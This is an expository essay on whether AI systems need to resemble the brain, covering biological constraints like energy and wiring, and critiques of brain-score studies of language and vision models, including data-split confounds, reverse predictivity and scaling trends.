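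The Rubik's cube is one of his examples. A system with enough computation can solve any scrambled cube in 20 moves or fewer, while the fastest human solvers take around 50. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. This takes extra moves, but the method fits in a short booklet and a person can carry it out. Breaking a problem into subgoals seems like a basic part of reasoning, yet a system with enough computing power could plan the entire solution without them.

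Griffiths uses a framework called rational metareasoning, in which an agent chooses the computation *c* that maximises

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_c[u(a)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected value *u* of the best action *a* that the computation finds. The second is a penalty for the time and effort the computation takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule of thumb finds an action worth 0.80 and a long search finds one worth 0.95. For a person, the penalty is 0.05 for the rule of thumb and 0.40 for the search, so the rule of thumb scores higher, 0.75 to 0.55. For a machine, the penalty for the search is only 0.01, so the search scores 0.94, while the rule of thumb scores at most 0.80. The person is therefore right to use the rule of thumb, but a machine that copied the person would do worse than one that searched.

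Each of the brain's limits may have affected its design:

- **Lifetime.** Griffiths puts the experience available to one person at well under a million hours, which makes inborn biases valuable. A developer can often add more data instead.
- **Communication.** Griffiths thinks that teaching, and to some extent language itself, developed because people can't copy brains as developers copy trained networks.
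- **Wiring and skull size.** White matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, grows faster than the grey matter it serves. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, cite a study of 59 mammal species in which white matter volume rose as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. Ten times as much grey matter thus came with about 17 times as much white matter. A skull has little room for this, which favours short connections and specialised regions. Attention, by contrast, lets every token draw on every other.
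- **Speed.** A signal can take more than 15 milliseconds to cross between the two halves of the human brain along thin fibres. Light in an optical cable covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time. The brain has to keep cooperating neurons close together and do a great deal in parallel, whereas a company can spread one computation over several buildings.
- **Survival.** Evolution favours animals that live long enough to reproduce, and Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) points out that it never set out to maximise intelligence. A brain also has to manage hunger, fear and breathing.

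The link between most of these limits and a particular feature of the brain is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can rerun evolution with, for example, a larger skull. Energy is the exception because it allows a calculation.

### The price of a spike

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). In infants, the share of energy is closer to half. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how much neural activity that energy can support.

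Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and after each one the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane. Lennie estimated that this takes 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. Most of the cortex's fuel goes on other things, such as general upkeep and keeping resting neurons ready to fire. He calculated that about 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> molecules a minute remain for spikes, to be shared among 19 billion neurons. The average neuron can therefore afford

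$$\frac{3.9\times10^{20}}{60 \times 2.2\times10^{9} \times 1.9\times10^{10}} \approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per second}$$

A neuron sending a strong signal fires at around 50 spikes per second. At that rate, only one neuron in 312 could be strongly active at once, even if all the others were silent. When Lennie chose assumptions that lowered the energy needed per spike, the estimated average firing rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. An average of 1.8 would need more energy than the whole brain now uses.

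The brain therefore has to represent things with few active neurons and move energy to whichever regions need it. Lennie thinks this helps explain why people have selective attention. If so, human attention is partly a way to ration energy, which makes it even less like the attention operation in a transformer.

A data centre can use far more power than a brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts for the brain, where most sources say 20, and 21 million watts for Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper appeared. That is over a million times as much power on either estimate. Energy use in a data centre also depends less on activity than it does in the brain. In an ordinary network layer, a chip does the same multiplication whether a unit's activation is large or zero, so keeping 99% of the units silent saves almost no energy unless engineers design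 the system to skip them. A sparse code that is close to ideal for the cortex could therefore waste most of the layer's computation.

The energy comparison is rough. Leo Kozachkov, who led the astrocyte work, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that researchers dispute what to compare, since the energy that went into "training" a brain could include hundreds of millions of years of evolution. AI companies also pay for electricity, and some now use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Developers are under the same pressure to save energy that produced the brain's sparse activity, but it is weaker.

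### Unnecessary does not mean useless

A single AI system that has an ability without resembling the brain is enough to show that the ability does not require such a resemblance. Transformers lack the brain's recurrence and internal timing, so none of the abilities they already have requires those two features. For abilities that no AI system has yet, the success of transformers is only a precedent.

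The argument from biological limits is more general but shows only what is possible. Let *B* be the designs that a brain could carry out, *D* those that a data centre could, and *f*(*x*) how well design *x* performs. Then

$$B \subseteq D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{x \in B} f(x) \;\leq\; \max_{x \in D} f(x)$$

The best design for a data centre is at least as good as the brain's, but the two could be the same, because a limit changes the best solution only if that solution would otherwise exceed it. Under the contravariance principle, fewer requirements leave more possible solutions, so dropping limits still makes a match less likely.

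*B* also probably does not lie wholly inside *D* in practice. A large enough computer could in principle simulate any brain circuit, but today's chips run some kinds of computation far more efficiently than others. Transformers are themselves a solution found within the limits of graphics chips and available training methods. Some of the brain's designs might be excellent but still perform badly on such hardware.

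Resemblance to the brain may still be useful, since some machines face much the same limits as people. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has little power and a slow link to Earth, and has to make decisions by itself. Borrowing some features of the brain may also help ordinary networks. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University told Quanta Magazine that his team's networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates, though he considers the work preliminary and warns that too much biological detail makes a network expensive to run. Donoso argues that any human ability AI still lacks must exist somewhere in the brain, which makes the brain a natural place to look, though "not a certain bet".

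### Wiring, algorithm and representation

Two systems can resemble each other in their wiring, meaning their parts and how those parts connect. They can also share an algorithm, the series of operations that turns an input into an output. Or they can have similar representations, meaning that their activity arranges concepts in a similar way, so that, say, "dog" and "wolf" produce similar patterns within each system. One kind of resemblance does not guarantee another. Two computers with different chips can run the same sorting program, and two different sorting programs can produce the same list.

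| Kind of resemblance | Argument from architecture | Argument from biological limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Applies almost fully | Applies strongly, since energy, space and speed all affect wiring |
| Algorithm | Applies in part, because neurons might approximate attention | Applies in part, as with subgoals |
| Representation | Hardly applies | Applies to some features, such as sparse activity |

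Researchers disagree most about whether brains and transformers use similar algorithms. Ohmae and Ohmae think they do, since both learn by prediction and weigh earlier information by context. They think the main differences are in the circuitry and say these "may not be fundamental", because recurrent versions of transformers now perform comparably. Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, reply that similar activity is poor evidence of a similar algorithm. GPT-style transformers, BERT-style transformers and recurrent networks all produce activity that correlates with the brain's, although they process text differently, and researchers don't agree on which correlates best. Tosato and colleagues want tests that interfere with both systems, for instance by disabling parts of each and comparing what goes wrong.

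Part of this disagreement is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. In broad terms, a transformer and a brain may both predict the next input and weigh the context, but nobody has yet shown that a brain, like a transformer, compares each token with all the earlier ones at once.

The objections are weakest for representations, because different mechanisms can produce similar ones. The hippocampus and a neighbouring region contain place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. *Time-Local Transformer* describes transformers that learned spatial representations resembling both. Their position encoding was recurrent, which made them closer to the brain than a standard transformer, but it was their only recurrent component. They still used attention, and the resemblance appeared during learning.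 GPT-2's success at predicting activity in the brain's language network is another case, if its score reflects shared representations.

Shared limits could explain why brains and artificial networks develop similar codes. *Less is More* (2025) draws on the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's idea that the brain uses efficient codes because its neurons are unreliable and can carry only limited information. Artificial networks face versions of both problems. GPT-2 small has to represent about 50,000 tokens with 768 activations, so it reuses the same units for many tokens. Developers often add noise through dropout, which switches off random units during training. In both systems, a code that gives similar things similar patterns saves capacity and limits the damage when a few units fail.

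Moving information also takes a lot of energy in both brains and computers. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use, but these combine to predict synapse number* estimates that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take more than 60,000 times as much energy as adding them. It proposes copying how a neuron's branches process signals locally before passing anything on. Biological limits therefore give engineers a reason to ignore the brain only where their own systems don't have the same limits.

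### Does a shared solution belong to the brain?

Some critics object to the word "brain-like." If a network and a brain solve a problem in the same way, the reason may be that the problem favors that solution for any system. Aircraft makers call panels filled with hexagonal cells honeycomb, but such cells enclose space with very little wall because of their geometry, whether or not bees use them. Similarly, calling a network brain-like because it groups words by meaning may credit the brain with something any good language system would do. The word also suggests other brain-like traits, such as common sense or concern for other people, but a shared solution to one problem gives no reason to expect them.

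A supporter of the convergence view can accept most of this, because the view already holds that the resemblance comes from the problem being solved. The objection is stronger against the proposal to train AI on brain recordings. If every good solution to a problem requires some feature, a network should acquire it by learning to solve the problem, without the recordings. If the brain has the feature only because it is short of energy or space, an AI in a data centre may be better off without it. The recordings might help only with useful features that the problem does not require and engineers have not yet found, such as the brain's apparently efficient way of training recurrent circuits.

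## Does a high score show that model and brain compute alike?

A network that processes sentences as the brain does should predict brain activity well. The reverse doesn't follow, because a network that works quite differently might predict it well too. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{alike} \mid \text{high score})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{alike})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{alike})}{P(\text{different})}$$

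Suppose 90% of networks that compute like the brain would score highly. If only 10% of other networks would also score highly, a high score multiplies the odds that a model computes like the brain by nine. If 80% of them would, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so it is very weak evidence. Nobody knows the real percentages, but researchers can build models that clearly don't work like a brain and see how well they score.

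### Neighbouring sentences

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) chose their test sentences from Pereira2018 at random. The sentences come in passages of three or four, so almost every test sentence had a neighbour in the fitting set. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the study's three data sets to see how this affected the results.

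fMRI recordings made close together in time resemble one another, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the text, such as the slowness of the blood response. If the fitting set contains the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage, a map can predict the response to the third without using its meaning. The activations only have to mark the four sentences as belonging together. A language model's activations do this, because it processes each sentence along with the earlier ones in its passage.

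To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no access to the text. It gives each sentence a list of numbers similar to those for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those for other passages. With a random split, this model predicted the Pereira2018 responses better than GPT2-XL did.

They then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success the simple model could account for:

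$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

*R*² is the share of the variance in the test responses that a model explains. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4% alone, the simple model explains 3%, and the two together explain 3.8% (invented figures). GPT2-XL then adds 0.8 points to the simple model, which is a fifth of its own 4%, so Ω is the remaining 80%. The measured Ω was 81.5% on Pereira-384 and 62.7% on Pereira-243.

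A contiguous split fixes this by keeping each passage whole, in either the fitting set or the test set. The model with no text then scores zero, because nothing links one passage to another. Switching from random to contiguous splits also changed which GPT2-XL layers scored best, from the early and late layers to the middle ones.

Some of what the textless model predicted may have been real language processing, since sentences in the same passage share a topic. A random split can't separate this effect of shared topic from the effect of recording the sentences close together in time.

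### Why an untrained model scores so well

Schrimpf and colleagues took the high score of untrained GPT2-XL as a sign that the transformer design itself favours brain-like processing. But when Feghhi and colleagues used contiguous splits on Pereira2018, the number of words in each sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained on Pereira-384 and 100% on Pereira-243.

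The activations reflect both sentence length and position for simple reasons. Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations over all the tokens of a sentence. GPT-2's activation function turns random inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, so the total grows with the number of tokens. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each token to mark its place in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but the same place always gets the same vector, so the third sentences of different passages have similar activations.

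Readers saw every sentence for four seconds, so longer sentences meant more words per second. The language network unsurprisingly responds to that, but its response is not evidence for or against transformers being a brain-like design.

### What is left for context

Trained GPT2-XL did better than the untrained model. To find out what accounted for the improvement, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity and calculated Ω at each step.

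| Features included | Pereira-384 | Pereira-243 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also separate vectors for a word's different senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also the grammatical structure of the sentence | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A fixed vector represents "mouse" the same way whether it means the animal or the computer device. The researchers replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for before choosing the vectors, and that step takes some understanding of context. Even without it, GloVe's fixed vectors together with length and position accounted for 85.4% and 90.1% of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira2018. Hardly any of the score depended on GPT2-XL's ability to represent a word differently in different sentences.

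When a simple and a complex feature predict the same part of the response, the calculation credits the simple one, so these percentages don't mean that the language network merely counts words and looks them up. GPT2-XL may well match how the brain handles context, in ways that coincide with word meaning in these sentences. GPT2-XL by itself explained only 3 to 4% of the variance in the responses, and a tenth of that would be hard to detect in fewer than 400 sentences. The data set therefore can't show whether the match extends beyond the simple features.

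The other two data sets were no better. In Fedorenko2016, a word's position in its eight-word sentence accounted for 81.6% of the variation in brain activity that trained GPT2-XL explained. Activity in that data set rises over the course of a sentence, and earlier researchers had linked this rise to the building up of the sentence's meaning, so position may stand in for something linguistic. In Blank2014, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once each story was kept entirely in either the fitting set or the test set.

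### Which of the 2021 findings hold up

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 45 models and three ways of extracting activations. With contiguous splits, most of the main results of the 2021 study disappeared:

- GPT-type models no longer consistently beat BERT-type models or recurrent networks.
- A model that scored well on one data set did not reliably score well on another. Leaving out the two models with fixed word vectors, only one of nine comparisons showed a significant correlation.
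- Among the models that use context, better next-word prediction did not go with a higher brain score. The correlation appeared only when the researchers included the fixed-vector models, which score lower than all the others.

The models that use context still beat those that don't. But a model containing only position and word rate rivalled the context models on the Fedorenko2016 dataset and beat them on Blank2014. Part of the context models' advantage may therefore come from keeping track of position.

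This removes much of the support that the 43-model comparison gave to the convergence view. Schrimpf and colleagues had argued that prediction was special because brain scores correlated with performance on next-word prediction but not on the GLUE tasks. Both results came from random splits, and the correlation with next-word prediction has now failed to hold on the same data.

The debate over whether word meaning or grammar contributes more to brain similarity has the same problem. Using random splits of the Pereira2018 data set, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* that word meaning matters most. Hadidi and colleagues found that, in the same data set, position and word rate alone account for about 55% of what GloVe's word meanings explain and over 80% of what a grammatical representation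 explains. They consider the data set unsuitable for distinguishing the contributions of meaning and grammar.

Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, reviewed a draft of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct", but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. In a spot-check, he found that Caucheteux and King, Goldstein and colleagues, and the laboratory of the neuroscientist Alexander Huth all used contiguous splits or held out whole stories. Caucheteux and King also found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people, whereas the three disputed data sets have ten, five and five participants.

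He also questioned the choice of voxels. The test that locates the language network selects voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, but fitting a map requires voxels whose responses vary between sentences. Many voxels that language models predict well lie outside the network, and the simple features might have done worse there.

Hadidi and colleagues accept most of this in the published version. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other language data sets, only one used random splits, and they describe the evidence on next-word prediction in those data as mixed but leaning positive. Stricter splits therefore lower the scores but do not eliminate them. In another defence, Parra (2026) found in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that the correlations with fMRI remain after the activations are reduced to fewer dimensions, so the large number of activations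 does not produce them.

The larger studies still do not rule out simple explanations for high scores. Many control for word rate, but few control for position. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* was the first to report that responses drift during roughly the first 100 seconds of a story, which could raise the score of a model that tracks position.

### Features that many systems share

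Even a score without these faults could mislead researchers about what the brain is doing. Antonello and Huth (2024) used data from people who each listened to five hours of stories. They also found that language models that were better at predicting the next word got better brain scores, but they proposed that this was because the models discover features that are useful for language in general.

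Finding the same feature in a language model and in the brain doesn't reveal which task the brain performs, because different tasks can require the same feature. For example, to predict the next word, a network needs to represent whether a noun refers to something alive, since living things are more likely to eat or speak. A translation program needs this feature too, as does a person following a story. Antonello and Huth also found that within one language model, the representations best at predicting the next word were worse models of the brain than some others.

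Vision researchers had found a similar problem. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine network architectures with fMRI responses in the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex to 62 pictures of objects. Once trained to recognise objects and fitted to the brain data, all nine predicted the responses about equally well. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) found a likely reason by comparing 162 vision models. The more a model's features resembled those of other models, the better it predicted IT activity in monkeys (a correlation of 0.74).

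Some matches between models and brains can't reflect a shared task. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested how well language models predict activity in the visual cortex of people and macaques looking at 1,000 photographs with captions. The pattern of scores was much the same in both species, though macaques have no language. This is evidence against researchers' suggestion that such models predict human visual activity because language shapes human vision.

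Flexible fitting further weakens a high score as evidence that model and brain compute alike. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* (2026) tested network units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces. These units did not respond the way the brain's category-selective regions do, and they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those regions' responses. A linear map can therefore build a face-selective response out of units that are not face-selective.

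*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested whether fitting can identify the right model. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model to generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 models to each set, and checked whether the model that had generated the set fitted best. Sometimes a different model fitted best, even though the right one was among the 20.

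When different architectures get equal scores, supporters of the convergence view can take this as evidence for it, since they expect different architectures to arrive at similar solutions. Sceptics think the measure is too coarse to distinguish the architectures. Deciding between these interpretations requires a measure on which two brains score as similar to each other and a poor model scores as similar to neither.

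### As close as two brains

Feather and colleagues propose such a standard in their NeuroAI Turing Test. Let *X*<sub>i</sub> be the recordings from person (or animal) *i*, *X*<sub>m</sub> the model's activations for the same stimuli, and *M* any measure of how far apart two sets of responses are. The researchers calculate two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

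A model passes if a statistical test can't tell the two sets of distances apart and the model's distances are not systematically larger. By this measure, the model could be another member of the group. Feather and colleagues require its behaviour to meet the same standard.

The usual noise ceiling measures how repeatable one person's responses are. Two people's responses generally match less closely than that, so models are closer to the limit when the limit is set by agreement between brains. On a widely used set of recordings from monkey IT, models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals. They fall well short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing, and Feather and colleagues say that no model has yet reached this standard for language.

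The test is easiest to pass with little data. With five volunteers there are ten pairs of people and only five comparisons between a person and the model, so a fairly poor model could pass. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the data, and recommend larger and harder experiments once a model passes. The result also depends on the similarity measure *M*, and passing is meaningless if the measure is badly chosen. CKA, for example, gives real sentences and random strings of tokens similar scores.

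A system that is better than people at a task fails the behavioural half of the test, because its performance distinguishes it from them. That standard makes sense for a model of the brain, but a company that wants the most capable system has no reason to try to pass.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Two people's brains should each predict the other. But neural predictivity measures only how well a model predicts the brain, so a model can have any number of features that the brain lacks without lowering its score. Reverse predictivity measures how well recorded neurons predict the model's units.

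*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; journal version 2026) tested how well vision networks predict neurons in macaque IT, and how well those neurons predict the networks' units. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Good networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, neurons predicted each other about equally well in both directions.

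Electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, and the missing ones might have predicted the rest of the network. The comparison between monkeys partly addresses this concern, since an equally limited sample from one monkey did predict the sample from the other. But the electrodes may have missed the same features in both.

In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar report that the model units best predicted from neural activity were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how accurately people and monkeys told objects apart. The network's other units may still help it do its task, but in a way that primates don't use.

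In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, look for the strictest kind of map that still translates one subject's responses into another's. They then use that kind of map in both directions between model and brain. In human fMRI of seven visual areas, the best candidate was ridge regression, a linear method. Matching units one to one was too strict even between two people. This partly defends the standard method, because it suggests that a linear map is no looser than the one needed between two human brains.

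Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary vision networks with topographic ones, whose training also constrains how units are laid out in space, as neurons are in the cortex. Mapping from the models to the brain hardly distinguished the two kinds, but mapping from the brain to the models clearly did, and in that direction networks with a moderate spatial constraint scored best.

Most such recordings come from animals that are only looking. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with IT recordings from two macaques, made while the monkeys passively viewed images and while they had to identify the objects in them. The networks matched IT less well during the task, even though engineers had optimised them to recognise objects.

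### Four hurdles for a language model

A score for one brain region doesn't measure how that region relates to others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) therefore describes each visual region by a profile of its similarity to every other region. A model layer that resembles a region should have the same profile. Many different vision models had equivalent scores on fMRI recordings of people watching videos, but they did not reproduce these profiles, whereas other people's brains did.

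*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combined this idea with several others in a procedure called L-PACT and applied it to small language models. The brain recordings came from electrodes in 19 patients and from magnetoencephalography of 11 volunteers. A result counts as alignment only if it passes four tests.

| Hurdle | What the model has to do | Results that looked positive | Results that passed |
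|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Beat a simple baseline and every control | 196 of 414 beat the baseline | 0 |
| Pattern | Match the brain's profile across recording sites better than any control | 1,224 of 2,304 resembled it | 0 |
| Removal | Lose accuracy for the matching brain signals in particular when one feature, such as word surprise, is missing | 2,710 of 4,320 removals lowered accuracy | 0 |
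| Reliability | Come close to the agreement between brain recordings | 809 reached at least a quarter of it | 0 |

The eight kinds of control for prediction included random numbers with the same dimensions as the activations, the model's own activations shifted in time, and activations for text with its words in a different order. All 196 results that beat the baseline scored lower than at least one control. Jia concludes that prediction scores alone are not enough to establish alignment.

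The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 35 of the 414 raw correlations were above zero, whereas other laboratories predict this sort of recording with some success, so the procedure may be poor at detecting even an ordinary match. A real model also has to beat the best of eight noisy controls, and if it were only as good as each of them, it would come first one time in nine. Some of the controls, such as the activations of a different layer, contain a good deal of real information about language, and Jia acknowledges that strict controls can remove some of the genuine effect.

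Jia checked that the procedure can give a positive result by planting an artificial signal in the data, which passed all four hurdles. In one of the two electrode data sets, a recording session from a brain passed the pattern hurdle when used in place of the model. In the other, one patient's brain did not pass when used in place of another's. No real brain has cleared all four hurdles, so a language model that fails them may be no less brain-like than a second human brain would appear on the same test. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems have.

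### Changing the size, closing the gap

Researchers can also check whether a network shares well-established properties of human perception, such as the ability to recognise a face whether it is near or far away. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (2026), volunteers saw pictures at two sizes, one three times as wide as the other. The face region of the brain responded more to faces than to objects at both sizes, and a region that responds most to scenes was just as stable. The network's corresponding features were only partly stable across the two sizes, so matching the brain at one size did not guarantee matching it at another.

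The Gestalt principles describe how people group what they see. Closure leads people to see a circle even when part of its outline is missing, and similarity leads them to group dots of the same colour. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on these two principles and compared the results with existing human data. A model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks poorly predicted how human-like its grouping was, and a model that grouped like people in one task often did not in another.

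Neither kind of test can prove that a network computes as the brain does, since the network might produce the same grouping by other means. Failing a test is more informative because it shows a difference from the brain that the network's score did not reveal.

### Sentences chosen to drive the brain

Defenders of language models can point to an experiment that did more than fit existing brain data. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues fitted a map from a GPT model to the language network's average response to 1,000 varied sentences. They then used the map to find new sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses. The sentences had the predicted effects when new volunteers read them in the scanner.

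This is a much harder test than predicting a few sentences held out of Pereira2018, because the readers and sentences were new and the researchers had chosen the sentences to be extreme. A map that relied on neighbouring recordings being similar would have failed. Feather and colleagues cite the work as an example of the principle that a model which reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it.

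Still, using a model to control brain responses doesn't require the model and the brain to share a mechanism. The map predicted only the overall strength of the response to each sentence, which Tuckute and colleagues found depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed the sentence was. Many different systems could estimate both. The experiment is good evidence that GPT models capture what makes the language network respond strongly, but weaker evidence about what the network does with a sentence.

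A similar method can reveal differences between models with similar scores. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, altered images in the direction that each model's fitted map associated with a neuron, and found differences between vision models that were not apparent from their ordinary scores. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests changing something inside language models and observing the effects, as biologists do with mice. Such changes could test a claim about mechanism if researchers could find a comparable change in people, for example in patients with damage to a particular brain region.

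### Inferences that survive

If the researchers held out whole passages or stories, and the model predicted brain activity better than sentence length, position, word rate and fixed word vectors did, we can safely infer that the model's activations contain information about the text that also affects the recorded brain activity. That is enough to make the model useful for tasks such as choosing stimuli or finding out which regions respond to which aspects of language.

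Comparing scores can show which property of a network affects its match to the brain, provided the networks differ in nothing else, as in Caucheteux and King's training runs. But a high score does not show that the brain performs the task the model was trained on, because features that help with many tasks would produce the same match. Evidence that the brain predicts words has to come from elsewhere, such as the brain activity Goldstein and colleagues recorded before a word began.

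Even a score at the noise ceiling does not establish that a model and the brain share an algorithm. On the three older language data sets, the order of the models changes with how researchers split the sentences into training and test sets. A developer who chose the top AI system in a ranking such as Brain-Score's might therefore only be picking the one that best tracks where a sentence comes in its passage.

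## Does similarity to the brain grow as models become more capable?

If the brain's way of handling language or images is the best one available, networks should resemble the brain more closely as they improve. A 2021 comparison of 43 models seemed to show this for language, because models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, but the link disappeared when Hadidi and colleagues applied stricter data splits. Larger studies have since tested the idea in two ways. Some compare finished models that differ in size or ability. Others score copies of one model saved at many points in its training, which differ in little except how much the model has learned. The two designs have tended to give different answers.

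### Bigger language models

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). Three people had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in the scanner, which gave around 33,000 measurements per voxel. Pereira2018, by comparison, has a few hundred sentences per reader. The researchers fitted a map from each model's activations to each voxel's responses and tested it on new stories.

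Predictions improved with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same amount. The model with 30 billion parameters had an average correlation only about 15% higher than the smallest model, which had 1/240 as many parameters. Fitting the map on brain data from ten times as many stories helped much more, improving its predictions by 122%.

The gains stopped above 30 billion parameters, and the researchers suspected that their fitting procedure was the cause. Because the blood response is slow, the map used each model's activations at four different delays. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 activations per token, so the map had 28,672 weights to fit for every voxel, slightly fewer than the number of measurements. The next larger model has 9,216 activations per token and needs 36,864 weights, too many for the data to determine.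 A wider model (one with more activations per token) can therefore score worse even if it represents language just as well. Width can also raise a score, because a larger set of activations is more likely to include some that track the brain. A curve of brain score against model size combines both effects with any real change in resemblance.

Electrode recordings show a similar rise. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, scored models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters against the brain activity of people listening to a 30-minute story. Larger models again predicted the activity better, with accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of model size. The trend survived when the researchers compressed the activations to fewer dimensions before fitting, so the larger models' greater width is unlikely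 to explain all of the improvement. The journal published the peer reviews with an earlier version, *Scale matters*, and one reviewer was less sure, because the compression seemed to lower the larger models' scores more and what the researchers called a plateau looked like a decline after 13 billion parameters.

In their reply to the reviewers, Hong and colleagues suggest why making models larger might stop increasing their similarity to the brain. A model's middle layers usually match the brain best, perhaps because they hold general information about meaning and context, while the last layers specialise in choosing the next token. Larger models seem to build the general representations in about as many layers as smaller ones do, so their additional layers would go into a specialised kind of prediction that the brain doesn't share.

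*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of model size with that of instruction tuning, the further training on requests and good answers that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to an accompanying commentary, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025), larger models matched people's reading behaviour and brain activity better, but instruction tuning brought no similar benefit. (Nastase is also a co-author of the electrode study.) *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) had concluded that instruction tuning does make models more similar to the brain. If Gao and colleagues are right, instruction tuning makes models much more useful to people but does little for their brain similarity.

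More recent models reach the plateau at a smaller size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) tested the Qwen, LLaMA and DeepSeek families on brain recordings from nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters scored reliably worse than larger ones, but models with 3 billion did as well as those with 7 or 14 billion. The paper describes this as a local plateau that does not overturn the wider scaling trend.

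### The 630-model study

The strongest evidence that similarity grows with ability comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people as each looked at thousands of photographs. The vision networks processed the photographs, while the language models read captions inside a prompt asking them to consider the image described.

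Shen and colleagues measured similarity with a version of CKA that gives most weight to pairs of stimuli with similar activity patterns. They divided the cortex into 180 regions, took activations from about three-quarters of the way through each model, and averaged each model's scores over the nine best-matching regions (5%).

For language models, similarity to the brain had a correlation of 0.89 with LLM Leaderboard 2, a combined score from tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. Correlations with the individual tests ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. For vision networks, the correlation with accuracy on ImageNet was 0.53. Similarity therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation in leaderboard scores and 28% of the variation in ImageNet accuracy.

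Model size could also explain the language result. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models usually do better on such tests. If larger size also raises CKA scores, ability and similarity will rise together whether or not one depends on the other. Two of the comparisons hold size constant. A differently fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the standard one on both the leaderboard and similarity, and a variant of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did worse than its standard version on both. Two pairs are too few to settle the question, but they are consistent with size being an incomplete explanation.

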